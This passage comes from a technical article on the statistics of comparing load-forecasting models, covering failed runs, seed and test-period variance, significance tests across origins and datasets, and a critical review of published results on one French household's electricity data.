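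Hu and Ai count a run as failed if its test MSE is more than twice that of PatchTST without the related variables. They include failed runs in the averages, which puts iTransformer's average MSE on Weather 86.5% above PatchTST's. They trained most models with one shared protocol, and a different setup might have avoided the failures. After Brigato and colleagues tuned iTransformer for a different task on Weather, its mean MSE over three runs was 0.239 and its best was 0.237, so none of those runs appears to have failed.

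Brigato and colleagues reported a more extreme case on the exchange-rate data. TimeMixer's mean MSE was 33,705, while the average of its best runs was 1.40. Nearly all of the excess came from the 336-day horizon, where the mean was 134,815 and the best run was 1.58. If only one of the three runs failed, its MSE was about 404,000. The failure raised TimeMixer's average MSE over all 14 datasets to 2,408, although its average rank of 3.00 was similar to those of the other four models.

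Brigato and colleagues name TimeMixer as the only model with convergence problems, but their results suggest two more cases at 96 steps. On Beijing air-quality data, PatchTST has a mean MSE of 1.67 across runs and a best of 0.52. On benzene concentration data, TimeXer has a mean of 0.329 and a best of 0.012. In each case, at least one run must have been far worse than the best.

This problem is easy to miss with only a few runs. If a model fails in 40% of training runs, a single run has a 60% chance of showing nothing wrong. Even five successful runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

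Authors should define a failed run before the test and report how many runs failed. Suppose five runs have MSEs of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 1.00 and 1.10. The mean is 0.67, the median is 0.42, and the mean of the three successful runs is 0.41. Readers need the failure count and at least two of these figures to see what happened, because the mean of all five runs is not close to the MSE of any one of them.

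Dropping the two bad runs without saying so would hide the extra training needed to get a usable model. A company could detect such failures on validation data and train again, which at this failure rate would take an average of 1.7 attempts per usable model. An author can build the same restart rule into the test if the rule uses only validation error and applies to every model. Hu and Ai's definition relies on test error, so it can describe failures but isn't suitable for deciding which runs to repeat.

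### Extra seeds cannot replace extra test periods

Suppose an author trains each of two models $R$ times and tests every run on the same $P$ test periods. This gives $P\times R$ measured gaps. If the periods and the runs are independent samples, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{period}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}{PR}.$$

The first variance measures how much the gap, averaged over seeds, changes from one period to another. The second measures how much the gap, averaged over periods, changes from one pair of runs to another. The third measures the interaction between periods and runs, since a particular run may do well in summer and badly in winter.

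For illustration, let the three standard deviations be 10, 5 and 5 watts of MAE. The standard error of the average gap is then:

| | 1 run | 5 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test period | 12.2 W | 10.5 W | 10.0 W |
| 4 test periods | 7.5 W | 5.6 W | 5.0 W |
| 12 test periods | 6.0 W | 3.7 W | 2.9 W |

With a single test period, the standard error cannot fall below 10 W, however many seeds are used. Testing one trained pair of models (one run of each) on four periods gives 7.5 W, a lower standard error than testing 100 pairs on one period, with a hundredth of the training. With only one run per model, adding test periods cannot bring the standard error below 5 W.

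Twelve consecutive months are not fully independent, so they count as fewer than twelve periods.

A schedule that retrains the models for each period can also use new seeds each time, which divides the run variance by $PR$ instead of $R$. In the example, one new run in each of 12 periods gives a standard error of 3.5 W, slightly lower than that of five fixed runs tested on all 12. The monthly retraining proposed for the Sceaux house would therefore average out much of the variation between training runs, even with one run per month, if each month uses a new seed.

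*SpikeProphecy* (2026) reports both kinds of variation, though for recordings of brain activity rather than load. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.0003 for the top models, while the standard error across 39 recording sessions was about 0.015. Two networks differed by about 0.020, which is more than 60 times the seed standard deviation but only slightly more than the standard error across sessions, so *SpikeProphecy* treats their order as suggestive. Reporting only the seed variation would have made the ranking look almost certain.

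### How many runs to make

The number of runs depends on the smallest gap the author wants to detect. If two models each have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, detecting a true gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% level takes roughly

$$R\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per model. If the ± values of Tian and colleagues are standard deviations, $s$ is about 0.0035. A gap of 0.005 then requires about eight runs per model, and one of 0.002 about 50. For models as stable as LeapTS, the formula gives less than one run, but an author needs a few to find out that they are stable.

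A reasonable approach is to start with five runs per model, estimate $s$, and then fix the final number of runs before comparing the averages. Adding runs until one's own model has the better average would be another form of selection. More runs also add little once the run and interaction terms are small compared with the period term. In the example above, that takes a few runs with one test period but many more with twelve.

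Whether to repeat the tuning depends on the claim. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), the EntroPE paper, selects one configuration for each dataset and horizon and reports the mean of three seeds. Any spread between those seeds shows only how much results vary when the chosen configuration is retrained. A claim about the whole method, including its tuning, needs several independent searches for settings, each followed by new training runs.

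Repeating the search takes a lot of compute. One search of 40 trials followed by five final runs takes 45 fits, while five searches with one final run each take 205. If this is too much, an author can repeat the search two or three times for the leading models only.

The available evidence on repeated tuning is fairly reassuring. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeats both training and model selection with three seeds for five networks on four datasets. Across the 20 combinations of network and dataset, the range of MSE between seeds had a median of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.052. The same architectures led across seeds, although the exact rankings varied. Brigato and colleagues also ran a second search for four models on ten datasets at 96 steps. The averages of the final runs changed little, except for PatchTST on the Beijing data and TimeXer on the benzene data,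 the same two cases in which a run seems to have failed. The ten datasets did not include UCI Electricity.

### Averaging the forecasts of several runs

The average error of several runs estimates how well one typical run will do, whereas averaging their forecasts creates a new model, called an ensemble. If two runs forecast 1.6 and 2.2 kW for an hour in which the house uses 2.0 kW, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast, 1.9 kW, has a squared error of 0.01.

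The improvement follows from an exact formula. If $\bar y$ is the average of the forecasts $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k$, then

$$(\bar y-y)^2=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k(\hat y_j-y)^2-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k(\hat y_j-\bar y)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the runs disagree. An ensemble's MSE is therefore never higher than the average MSE of its members, and the ensemble helps most when their forecasts differ widely. Unlike the gain from reporting the best test error, this gain is real, because a utility can train five networks and average their forecasts every day.

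Comparing an ensemble of the new model with single runs of the baselines is unfair, because part of the ensemble's lead comes from averaging. Authors can report single runs for all models, ensembles of equal size for all models, or both. An ensemble's accuracy also varies with its seeds, though usually less than a single run's. Splitting fifteen runs into three separate ensembles of five gives a rough estimate of that variation.

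## Testing whether a difference between models is real

An author who has measured gaps over many forecast origins, training runs or datasets can use a significance test to check whether chance alone could easily produce them. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if there is no true difference. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as significant. The right test depends on the claim:

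| Claim | What has to vary in the test | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained models differ in accuracy on this load | Forecast origins | Diebold–Mariano, Giacomini–White, block bootstrap |
| One training method produces better models for this load than another | Test periods and training runs | Paired test on the gap in each period |
| One method usually wins on new datasets | Datasets | Sign test for two methods, Friedman test for more |

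Five thousand forecasts from one pair of trained networks can support a claim about only those two networks. The forecasts don't show how the accuracy gap would change with new random seeds or for another house.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed a test of whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust $t$ statistic, an average divided by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation.

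For each forecast origin $t$, take model B's error minus model A's, using whichever error measure the comparison is about:

$$d_t = L(e_{B,t})-L(e_{A,t}).$$

For a day-ahead forecast, $L$ can be the MAE over the 24 hours. If the models are equally accurate, the expected value of $d_t$ is zero. With $T$ origins, the measured gap is the average $\bar d$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1T\Big[\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac kT\Big)\gamma_k\Big],$$

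where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. The errors of an ideal forecast $h$ steps ahead are unrelated once they are $h$ or more steps apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore keep only the first $h-1$ covariances, which gives

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k,\qquad \text{DM}=\sqrt T\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}.$$

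In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant. In a small one, $\hat\omega^2$ tends to be too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, give the usual correction, which dates from 1997:

$$\text{DM}^*=\sqrt{T+1-2h+\frac{h(h-1)}{T}}\;\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}.$$

Its threshold comes from the $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom.

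Diebold and Mariano explicitly allow forecast errors that are not normal, although Hewamalage and colleagues write that the Diebold-Mariano test assumes normally distributed data. The average difference must be roughly normal, but this is a much weaker condition when there are many forecast origins.

### A worked example

Suppose two models forecast the Sceaux house's load for the next three days, starting from each of twelve successive midnights. B's MAE minus A's, in watts, is

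50, 60, 40, 10, −20, −30, −10, 10, 30, 40, 40, 20.

The average is 20 W in A's favour. The variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 750. An author who treats the twelve values as independent sets $h=1$ and gets

$$\sqrt{11}\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{750}}=2.42.$$

The threshold for twelve values is 2.20, so the gap looks significant, with a p-value of about 0.03.

But successive forecasts share two of their three days, so $h=3$. The covariances are $\hat\gamma_1=542$ and $\hat\gamma_2=108$, and the variance becomes $750+2(542+108)=2{,}050$. The corrected statistic is

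$$\sqrt{12+1-6+0.5}\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{2{,}050}}=1.21,$$

with a p-value of about 0.25. The measured gap is the same, but two equally good models would show one this large about a quarter of the time.

The formula accounts for correlation caused by overlapping forecasts, but not for errors that persist from day to day. For day-ahead forecasts issued each midnight, which do not overlap, it includes no covariances. If the daily gaps have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the uncorrected statistic is about 1.7 times too large. Authors should plot the autocorrelation of $d_t$ and include further covariances if it is still clearly above zero after $h-1$ steps.

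### When the variance estimate fails

The sum of covariances can be negative, in which case the test statistic cannot be computed. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues with forecasts six steps ahead, this happened in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples of eight, but rarely in samples of 64. Treating the negative estimate as zero makes the statistic infinite, so every such case counts as significant.

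One remedy is to give distant covariances less weight. Bartlett weights do this by multiplying the covariance at lag $k$ by $1-k/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the last lag included, and the resulting total is never negative. Harvey and colleagues found that a different estimator, based on the frequencies in the series, worked best for forecasts several steps ahead.

Strong autocorrelation is harder to fix. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and counted how often a test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference. One forecast missed the movements of a variable whose correlation from one step to the next was $\varphi$. These are the results for samples of 100 forecasts with Bartlett-type weights:

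| $\varphi$ | False findings, few lags | False findings, lags up to the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 13.6% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 21.4% |

Using more lags reduced false findings but also made real differences harder to detect. In a case with a real difference and $\varphi=0$, the test detected it 99.5% of the time with few lags and 88.4% with all lags.

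Coroneo and Iacone warn that this problem is common when a good forecast is compared with a naive one, because the naive forecast may be wrong in the same direction for a long time. They compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a rolling average over 44 quarters. Two quarters ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.35, about a third of the rolling average's 1.02. The test statistic was 2.84 with a short range of lags, which was significant, but fell to 1.92 with a longer range and was no longer significant. A seasonal naive load forecast can cause the same problem after a household installs electric heating, because the forecast's errors will persist as long as it copies days from before the change.

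### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. Resampling single days would destroy the autocorrelation, so the block bootstrap draws whole stretches of successive days:

1. Cut the series of daily gaps into blocks, for instance of two weeks.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new series is as long as the original.
3. Compute its average gap.
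4. Repeat a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Resampling single days from the twelve differences above gives an interval of roughly 4 to 35 W, which excludes zero. Resampling them in four blocks of three days gives −2 to 42 W, which includes zero. Four blocks are far too few for a real analysis, but a full year contains 26 blocks of two weeks.

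Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from. Authors can try blocks of one, two and four weeks and report whether the conclusion changes. For UCI Electricity, each draw should take the same dates for all clients, so that the effects of a shared heat wave stay together. Coroneo and Iacone cite simulations in which the bootstrap was reliable only when the dependence was not too strong for the sample size.

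### The Giacomini–White variant

Two models can be equally accurate on average but differ predictably from day to day. The Giacomini–White test checks whether information available at the forecast origin predicts which model will do better. In its simplest form, an author fits

$$d_t=a+b\,c_t+\text{noise},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a cold month and 0 for a warm one, and tests whether $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Without $c_t$, this reduces to the Diebold–Mariano test.

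In the earlier example, model A was better on warm days and model B on cold ones. Over a full year, B's MAE was only 0.003 kW lower, and a Diebold–Mariano test would probably find no significant difference. The Giacomini–White test could detect the seasonal pattern, which is useful because using A in warm months and B in cold ones would give an MAE 0.013 kW lower than always using B. Researchers have to choose in advance which condition to test, because searching through weekdays, temperatures and holidays will eventually turn up a pattern by chance.

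Giacomini and White also changed the test to compare forecasting methods, counting the training procedure and the length of its data window as part of each method. This suits models retrained on a sliding window of fixed length, because their estimation error never disappears. The test does not by itself account for variation between random seeds. If every retraining uses the same seed, the result applies only to the method with that seed.

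### Comparing training methods over runs and periods

A claim about training methods needs new training runs as well as new test periods. The comparison should be paired, meaning that the author subtracts the two models' errors within each period before averaging. In this invented example, each value is the mean MAE of five runs:

| Month | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.62 kW | 0.65 kW | 0.03 kW |
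| April | 0.48 kW | 0.50 kW | 0.02 kW |
| July | 0.36 kW | 0.37 kW | 0.01 kW |
| October | 0.50 kW | 0.54 kW | 0.04 kW |

January is hard to forecast for both models, and July is easy. An unpaired test treats this shared variation as noise and gives a $t$ statistic of 0.3. A paired test uses only the differences in the last column and gives 3.9, above the significance threshold of 3.2 for four values.

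Adding seeds can make a result look more certain than it is. Five runs of each model over twelve months produce 60 gaps, but those gaps are not independent. With the illustrative standard deviations used earlier for periods, runs and their interaction (10, 5 and 5 W), the true standard error of the average gap is 3.7 W. Treating the gaps as independent gives 1.6 W, which raises the $t$ statistic for an average gap of 5 W from 1.3 to 3.2.

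Averaging over seeds within each month and testing the twelve monthly gaps removes most of this error, but still misses part of the variation if the same five runs are used all year. If the models for the Sceaux house are retrained monthly with a new seed each time, the twelve gaps vary with both the month and the run. An ordinary paired test then accounts for both sources of variation, but not for any correlation between neighbouring months. With the same standard deviations and one run per month, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 11 W.

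Successive models in that schedule also train on largely the same observations, because the expanding window already contains almost three years of data at the first fit. The test therefore understates how much the results might change with a different training history.

### The Friedman test across datasets

Brigato and colleagues applied tests across datasets in the 2025 version of their study. They built iPatch, a new model that combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST, and compared it with five existing models on 14 datasets. It looked successful by the field's usual standards, with the best average rank and the second-best average MSE and MAE.

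The Friedman test uses only ranks, so one dataset with huge errors cannot dominate it. For $k$ models and $N$ datasets, let $r_j$ be model $j$'s average rank. If all models are equally good, each should average $(k+1)/2$, here 3.5. The statistic measures how far the ranks depart from that:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^k r_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\Big].$$

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
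| iPatch | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 3.50 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 |
| DLinear | 3.71 |
| iTransformer | 3.71 |

These ranks give a statistic of 1.14, far below the threshold of 11.07, and a p-value of 0.95. An alternative version of the test, which *RI-Loss* (2025) uses to evaluate a training method, converts the statistic to an $F$ value, which is 0.22 here, below the threshold of about 2.4. Neither version provides evidence of an overall winner.

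They do not show that the six models are equally good, however. After a significant Friedman test, authors often use the Nemenyi test to see which pairs differ. It requires the average ranks of two models to be at least

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ is 2.85 for six models at the 5% level. For 14 datasets that is a difference of 2.0 ranks, whereas the best and worst models here are 0.64 apart. A difference of 0.64 would need about 138 datasets to be significant.

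The difference in average rank needed for significance also grows with the number of models compared. With 14 datasets, it is 0.9 for three models and 3.6 for ten. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that adding poor models can therefore hide a difference between good ones.

### Eleven wins out of fourteen

Brigato and colleagues then compared the models in pairs with the sign test, which counts the datasets on which each model wins. If two models are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any dataset. The only significant result they report is that iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, with a p-value of 0.05. In every other pair, neither model won on more than eight.

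The exact probability of at least 11 wins is

$$\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=\frac{470}{16{,}384}=0.029.$$

Doubling the one-sided p-value to allow for a lead in either direction gives 0.057, just above the 5% threshold. Twelve wins would have given a p-value of 0.013, which is below the threshold.

Six models also form 15 pairs. Even if all six were equally good, almost one pair (15 × 0.057) would show a result this extreme on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0033, and a model then needs 13 wins to meet it.

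The p-value of 0.029 is best read as a hint that iPatch improves on iTransformer, not as proof, because Brigato and colleagues present it as part of a search through all pairs, after the Friedman test had found no overall difference. They designed iPatch as an improvement on iTransformer, so this pair was a natural one to test, and the p-value would have been appropriate if they had fixed that single comparison and its direction in advance.

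The sign test also ignores the size of each win, and a few large losses can outweigh many small wins. iTransformer lost on 11 datasets, but its MSE averaged over all datasets is 0.570, while iPatch's is 6% higher at 0.604. A user who cares about the average would choose iTransformer.

In the abstract of the larger 2026 journal version, Brigato and colleagues again call for statistical testing but give no test results. The values of 1.14 and 0.95 apply only to the six models of 2025, not to the larger study. With eight models there are 28 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold would fall to 0.0018.

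### Many comparisons and the model confidence set

The number of comparisons grows quickly in load forecasting. An author who tests two equally good models separately on each of 321 Portuguese clients should expect about 16 significant results by chance at the 5% level. Testing several horizons and error measures adds more false positives.

The Holm procedure controls the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons, and it loses less power than Bonferroni. For $m$ comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against $0.05/m$, the next against $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. With one new model and five baselines, they need only the five tests that involve the new model rather than all 15 pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0033 to 0.01.

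When no model has a special role, the model confidence set answers a more useful question than a list of pairs. It contains the models that the data cannot rule out as the best:

1. Start with all the models and their errors at each forecast origin.
2. Test whether all of them are equally accurate, usually with a block bootstrap.
3. If the test rejects this, remove the model that performs worst relative to the others.
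4. Repeat with the remaining models until the test no longer rejects.

In a large sample, the final set contains the best model with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. If four models have MAEs of 0.400, 0.404, 0.410 and 0.520 kW, the procedure might remove only the last. The remaining three may still differ in accuracy, because a short or noisy test can rule out few models.

A related method, multiple comparisons with the best, compares models by their ranks across forecasting tasks. *EpiCastBench* (2026) applies it to epidemic data. Two pretrained models had the best average ranks, TimesFM at long horizons and Chronos-2 at shorter ones, but the differences among the pretrained models were not significant. Someone who saw only the rankings might have concluded that long and short horizons need different models.

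### Few datasets and related datasets

A test on 14 datasets will miss most true differences. If one model wins on 70% of all datasets, the chance that it wins at least 12 of 14, as a significant sign test requires, is 16%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 datasets. The Friedman result may therefore reflect the small number of datasets as much as the similarity of the models.

One response is to count each series as a separate unit, as *SETAR-Tree* (2022) does to give the test more information. With six models and 321 independent clients, a difference of only 0.4 in average rank would be significant under the Nemenyi test. But if the clients provide only as much information as about five independent ones, as in the earlier estimate, the difference must be about 3.4. Treating each client separately is reasonable for a claim about clients in this file, provided the test allows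 for the correlation between them, but it cannot replace data from other countries.

Whole datasets can be related too. ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same electrical transformer at two time resolutions, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. If iPatch's 11 wins included all four, counting each transformer once would leave 9 wins out of 12, with a p-value of 0.15. *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, avoids reusing a dataset at several horizons because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little information.

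*fev-bench* also reports 95% intervals for each pair of models' win rate and relative error, instead of relying on rankings. It computes them from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the tasks, keeping all models' errors on a task together. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error with 100 independent tasks is about 10 percentage points. For iPatch's 11 wins out of 14, the exact 95% interval runs from 49% to 95%. It includes 50%, so the result is consistent with a tie.

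### The smallest useful gap

Hewamalage and colleagues note that with a very large number of series, even tiny differences between models can be statistically significant. A p-value alone therefore cannot show whether a difference matters in practice.

An author can deal with this by setting the smallest useful gap before the test and reporting a confidence interval afterwards. Suppose a gap below 10 W makes no practical difference to a household:

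| 95% interval for A's advantage | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 12 to 20 W | A is better by a useful amount |
| 2 to 6 W | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
| −4 to 5 W | There is no useful difference |
| −8 to 28 W | The data cannot settle the question |

The last two results are both non-significant, but only one of them is good evidence that the models are interchangeable.

The smallest useful gap in accuracy between models should be based on the costs of the decision that the forecast informs. If every megawatt-hour of error costs a grid operator €20, reducing the MAE by 4 MW saves about €700,000 a year. At the same price, reducing it by 10 W for one house saves less than €2 a year. Readers with different costs can compare their own threshold with the published interval.

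This calculation also shows in advance whether a test is long enough. Suppose the daily gap between two models for the Sceaux house has a standard deviation of 100 W and a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next. A year of testing is then worth about 122 independent days, and the interval is the measured gap plus or minus 18 W. Narrowing that to plus or minus 10 W would take more than three years of test data, leaving less than a year of the record for training.

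A company that must choose between two models for tomorrow, and that would pay the same to run either, can pick the one with the lower measured error even if the gap is not statistically significant. It needs stronger evidence if switching models is expensive, and so does an author who claims that a method is better in general.

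## Published results on the IHEPC household data, examined

Seven papers from 2019 to 2025 test new neural networks on data from the Sceaux house and take many of their baseline scores from one another. The reported RMSE on hourly data falls from 0.596 in the first paper to 0.031 in the last, but most of that fall probably comes from changes in scale and set-up rather than better forecasts.

### Seven papers on one house

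The chain starts with Kim and Cho (2019), in *Predicting residential energy consumption using CNN-LSTM neural networks*. They put a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over the input to detect local patterns, in front of an LSTM. In the abstract, they describe "almost perfect prediction performance". Le, Vo and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Electric Energy Consumption Prediction Using CNN and Bi-LSTM*, replaced the LSTM with a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). Their paper has 246 citations in Scopus.

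*Towards Efficient Electricity Forecasting in Residential and Commercial Buildings* (Khan, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) added an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence and expands it again. *Atrous Convolutions and Residual GRU Based Architecture for Matching Power Demand* (Khan, Haq and colleagues, 2021) combined filters whose inputs are spaced apart with a GRU that has shortcuts between layers.

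*Improving the Efficiency of Multistep Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting via R-CNN* (Alsharekh, Habib and colleagues, 2022) connects a CNN with shortcut connections to three LSTM layers. *Cascaded Deep Hybrid Models for Multistep Household Energy Consumption Forecasting* (Saad Saoud, AlMarzouqi and Hussein, 2022) uses a wavelet transform to split the load into slow and fast components, and a CNN-LSTM or a Transformer to forecast them. The latest of the seven, *Novel deep neural network architecture fusion* (Ahmed, Ali and colleagues, 2025), stacks a CNN, a BiLSTM and an LSTM.

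| Paper | Resolution | Horizon | Training / test | Scale of the errors | Baselines | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Cho | Minute, hour, day, week | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Linear regression, LSTM | Not in abstract |
| Le and colleagues | Minute, hour, day, week | One value | First 3 years / rest | Not stated | Linear regression, LSTM, CNN-LSTM | Not stated |
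| Khan and colleagues (2020) | Hour, day | Not stated | First 3 years / last year | Not stated; data standardised | Four own networks, published scores | Not stated |
| Khan and colleagues (2021) | Hour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; data scaled to 0–1 | Two parts of own model, published scores | Not stated |
| Alsharekh and colleagues | Hour, day | Not stated; 60 outputs | Not stated | Not stated; data scaled to 0–1 | Published scores | Not stated |
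| Saad Saoud and colleagues | Minute, hour, day, week | Several steps, recursive | First 3 years / rest | kW | Seven own models, published scores | Not stated |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Minute, hour, day, week | Not stated | 60/40, 70/30 and 5-fold | Not stated; data normalised | Published scores | Not stated |

These are the scores for each paper's best new model:

| Paper | Hourly RMSE | Hourly MAE | Hourly MAPE | Daily RMSE |
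|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Cho | 0.596 | 0.332 | 32.8 | 0.322 |
| Le and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.392 | 50.1 | 0.255 |
| Khan and colleagues (2020) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.02 or 0.11 |
| Khan and colleagues (2021) | 0.419 | 0.264 | – | – |
| Saad Saoud and colleagues | 0.418 | 0.264 | 35.0 | 0.238 |
| Alsharekh and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.014 | 1.02 | 0.045 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.019 | 50.3 | 0.016 |

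The first five papers have hourly RMSEs between 0.42 and 0.60, the last two have values near 0.03, and none fall in between.

Some published scores need careful reading even within one paper. Khan and colleagues (2020) give two different daily scores for the same model. Their hourly MSE of 0.19 implies an RMSE of 0.44, but they report 0.47. Their MAPE of 0.76 probably means 76%. If it meant 0.76%, dividing the MAE by it would give a typical load of 41 kW, but the house averages 1.09 kW.

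### Where the first baseline scores came from

In Le and colleagues' first results table, which is captioned as minute data, the CNN-LSTM has an MSE of 0.374 and the new model has an MSE of 0.051, which is 86% lower.

The CNN-LSTM scores in Le and colleagues' tables almost certainly come from Kim and Cho's paper, not from a new training run. Saad Saoud and colleagues quote Kim and Cho's RMSE, MAE and MAPE at all four resolutions, and these twelve numbers, rounded to three decimals, are identical to the ones Le and colleagues report. A retrained network would be very unlikely to match all twelve. Le and colleagues also list training and prediction times for every model, so they may have run the baselines again to time them.

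They do not state whether the two papers used the same split, and their own split is ambiguous. They describe a five-year record, with three years for training and two for testing, but the data cover just under four years. If they counted calendar years, the test runs from January 2009 to November 2010, about 23 months. If they counted from the first reading, the test starts in December 2009 and lasts about 11 months.

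The forecast horizons may also differ. A one-step forecast should have a much smaller error on minute data than on hourly data. The new model's RMSE fits this pattern (0.225 for minutes and 0.546 for hours), but the CNN-LSTM's does not (0.611 and 0.596). If Kim and Cho forecast many minutes at a time and Le and colleagues only one, the difference in horizon could explain most of the 86%.

Another possible explanation is specific to this dataset, which contains both voltage and current. Their product is close to the active power that the models predict. At 240 volts and 5 amperes, for example, a house draws at most 1.2 kW, and nearly that much if it mainly runs heaters. Le and colleagues give their network both variables but do not state the time gap between the last input and the target. If the inputs include the target minute, the network only has to learn to multiply the two. The same question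 applies to the other papers that use several input variables.

### Two winners on hourly data

The second table, which the caption labels as hourly, gives a mixed result:

| Model | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.425 | 0.502 | 83.74 |
| LSTM | 0.515 | 0.526 | 44.37 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.355 | 0.332 | 32.83 |
| New model (CNN and BiLSTM) | 0.298 | 0.392 | 50.09 |

Le and colleagues openly report a mixed ranking. The new model's MSE is 16% lower than the CNN-LSTM's, but its MAE is 18% higher and its MAPE 53% higher. The new model may predict peaks better and low-load hours worse, since MSE depends mostly on large errors and MAPE on errors when load is low.

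They then average each measure over the four resolutions and conclude that their model is best for most of the datasets. The minute data, where the comparison is least certain, account for 69% of their model's lead over the CNN-LSTM in average MSE.

The weekly result also relies on very little data. The new network has about 190,000 weights, but three years of data contain only 157 weeks. The test set contains either 49 or 99 weeks, depending on how the split is read. A ranking from so few values could easily change with another seed or another year.

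### Scores that change resolution

Later papers reuse these numbers, sometimes at the wrong resolution. In their hourly comparison, Khan and colleagues (2021) list the CNN-LSTM with an MSE of 0.37 and an RMSE of 0.61, which are its scores on minute data. Its hourly scores are 0.355 and 0.596, so the mistake makes the baseline look slightly worse.

The data resolution behind a CNN-GRU network's RMSE of 0.47 is less certain. Saad Saoud et al. and Ahmed et al. list this score under minute data, while Khan et al. (2021) and Alsharekh et al. list it under hourly data. At least two of the four tables must be wrong unless the network scored the same at both resolutions.

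Other errors are easier to spot. In the daily table of Alsharekh and colleagues, the LSTM's MAPE is 3872, while earlier papers report 38.72. Their hourly table lists one network with an MSE of 0.038 and an RMSE of 0.058. The square of 0.058 is about 0.003, which is the value listed as the MAE, so the MSE and MAE were probably swapped.

### Are the smallest errors in kilowatts?

The scores of Alsharekh and colleagues allow a check on their units, because they include $R^2$, the share of the load's variance that the forecasts explain. From

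$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s^2}\qquad\text{it follows that}\qquad s=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the load in the test.

| Series | RMSE | $R^2$ | Implied $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceaux, hourly | 0.0325 | 0.9841 | 0.26 |
| Sceaux, daily | 0.0447 | 0.9759 | 0.29 |
| AEP, a region of the PJM grid, hourly | 0.0223 | 0.9907 | 0.23 |

Saad Saoud and colleagues give the standard deviation of the house's daily load as 0.41 kW. The standard deviation of its hourly load must be at least as large, because averaging hours into days removes variation. The implied value of 0.26 is therefore at least a third too low to be in kilowatts.

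The PJM result also suggests that the error was computed on rescaled data. The grid data are in megawatts, so an RMSE of 0.0223 would mean a typical error of about 22 kW for a regional grid, roughly the demand of 20 houses like the one in Sceaux. Alsharekh and colleagues scaled their data to between 0 and 1 before training and probably computed most of the errors on that scale.

This is not proof, because a test period with less variable load would also lower the standard deviation, and the paper does not state the split. The MAPE is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Dividing the hourly MAE by a MAPE of 1.024% gives a typical load of 1.41, which is plausible in kilowatts but impossible on a scale that ends at 1. However, the MAPE may come from the original data, or it may be a fraction rather than a percentage, since the formula in the paper lacks the factor of 100.

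A change of units alone can't explain the high $R^2$, because multiplying all loads and forecasts by a constant leaves $R^2$ unchanged. Given the standard deviation of 0.41 kW, Saad Saoud and colleagues' best daily RMSE corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.66, far below 0.976.

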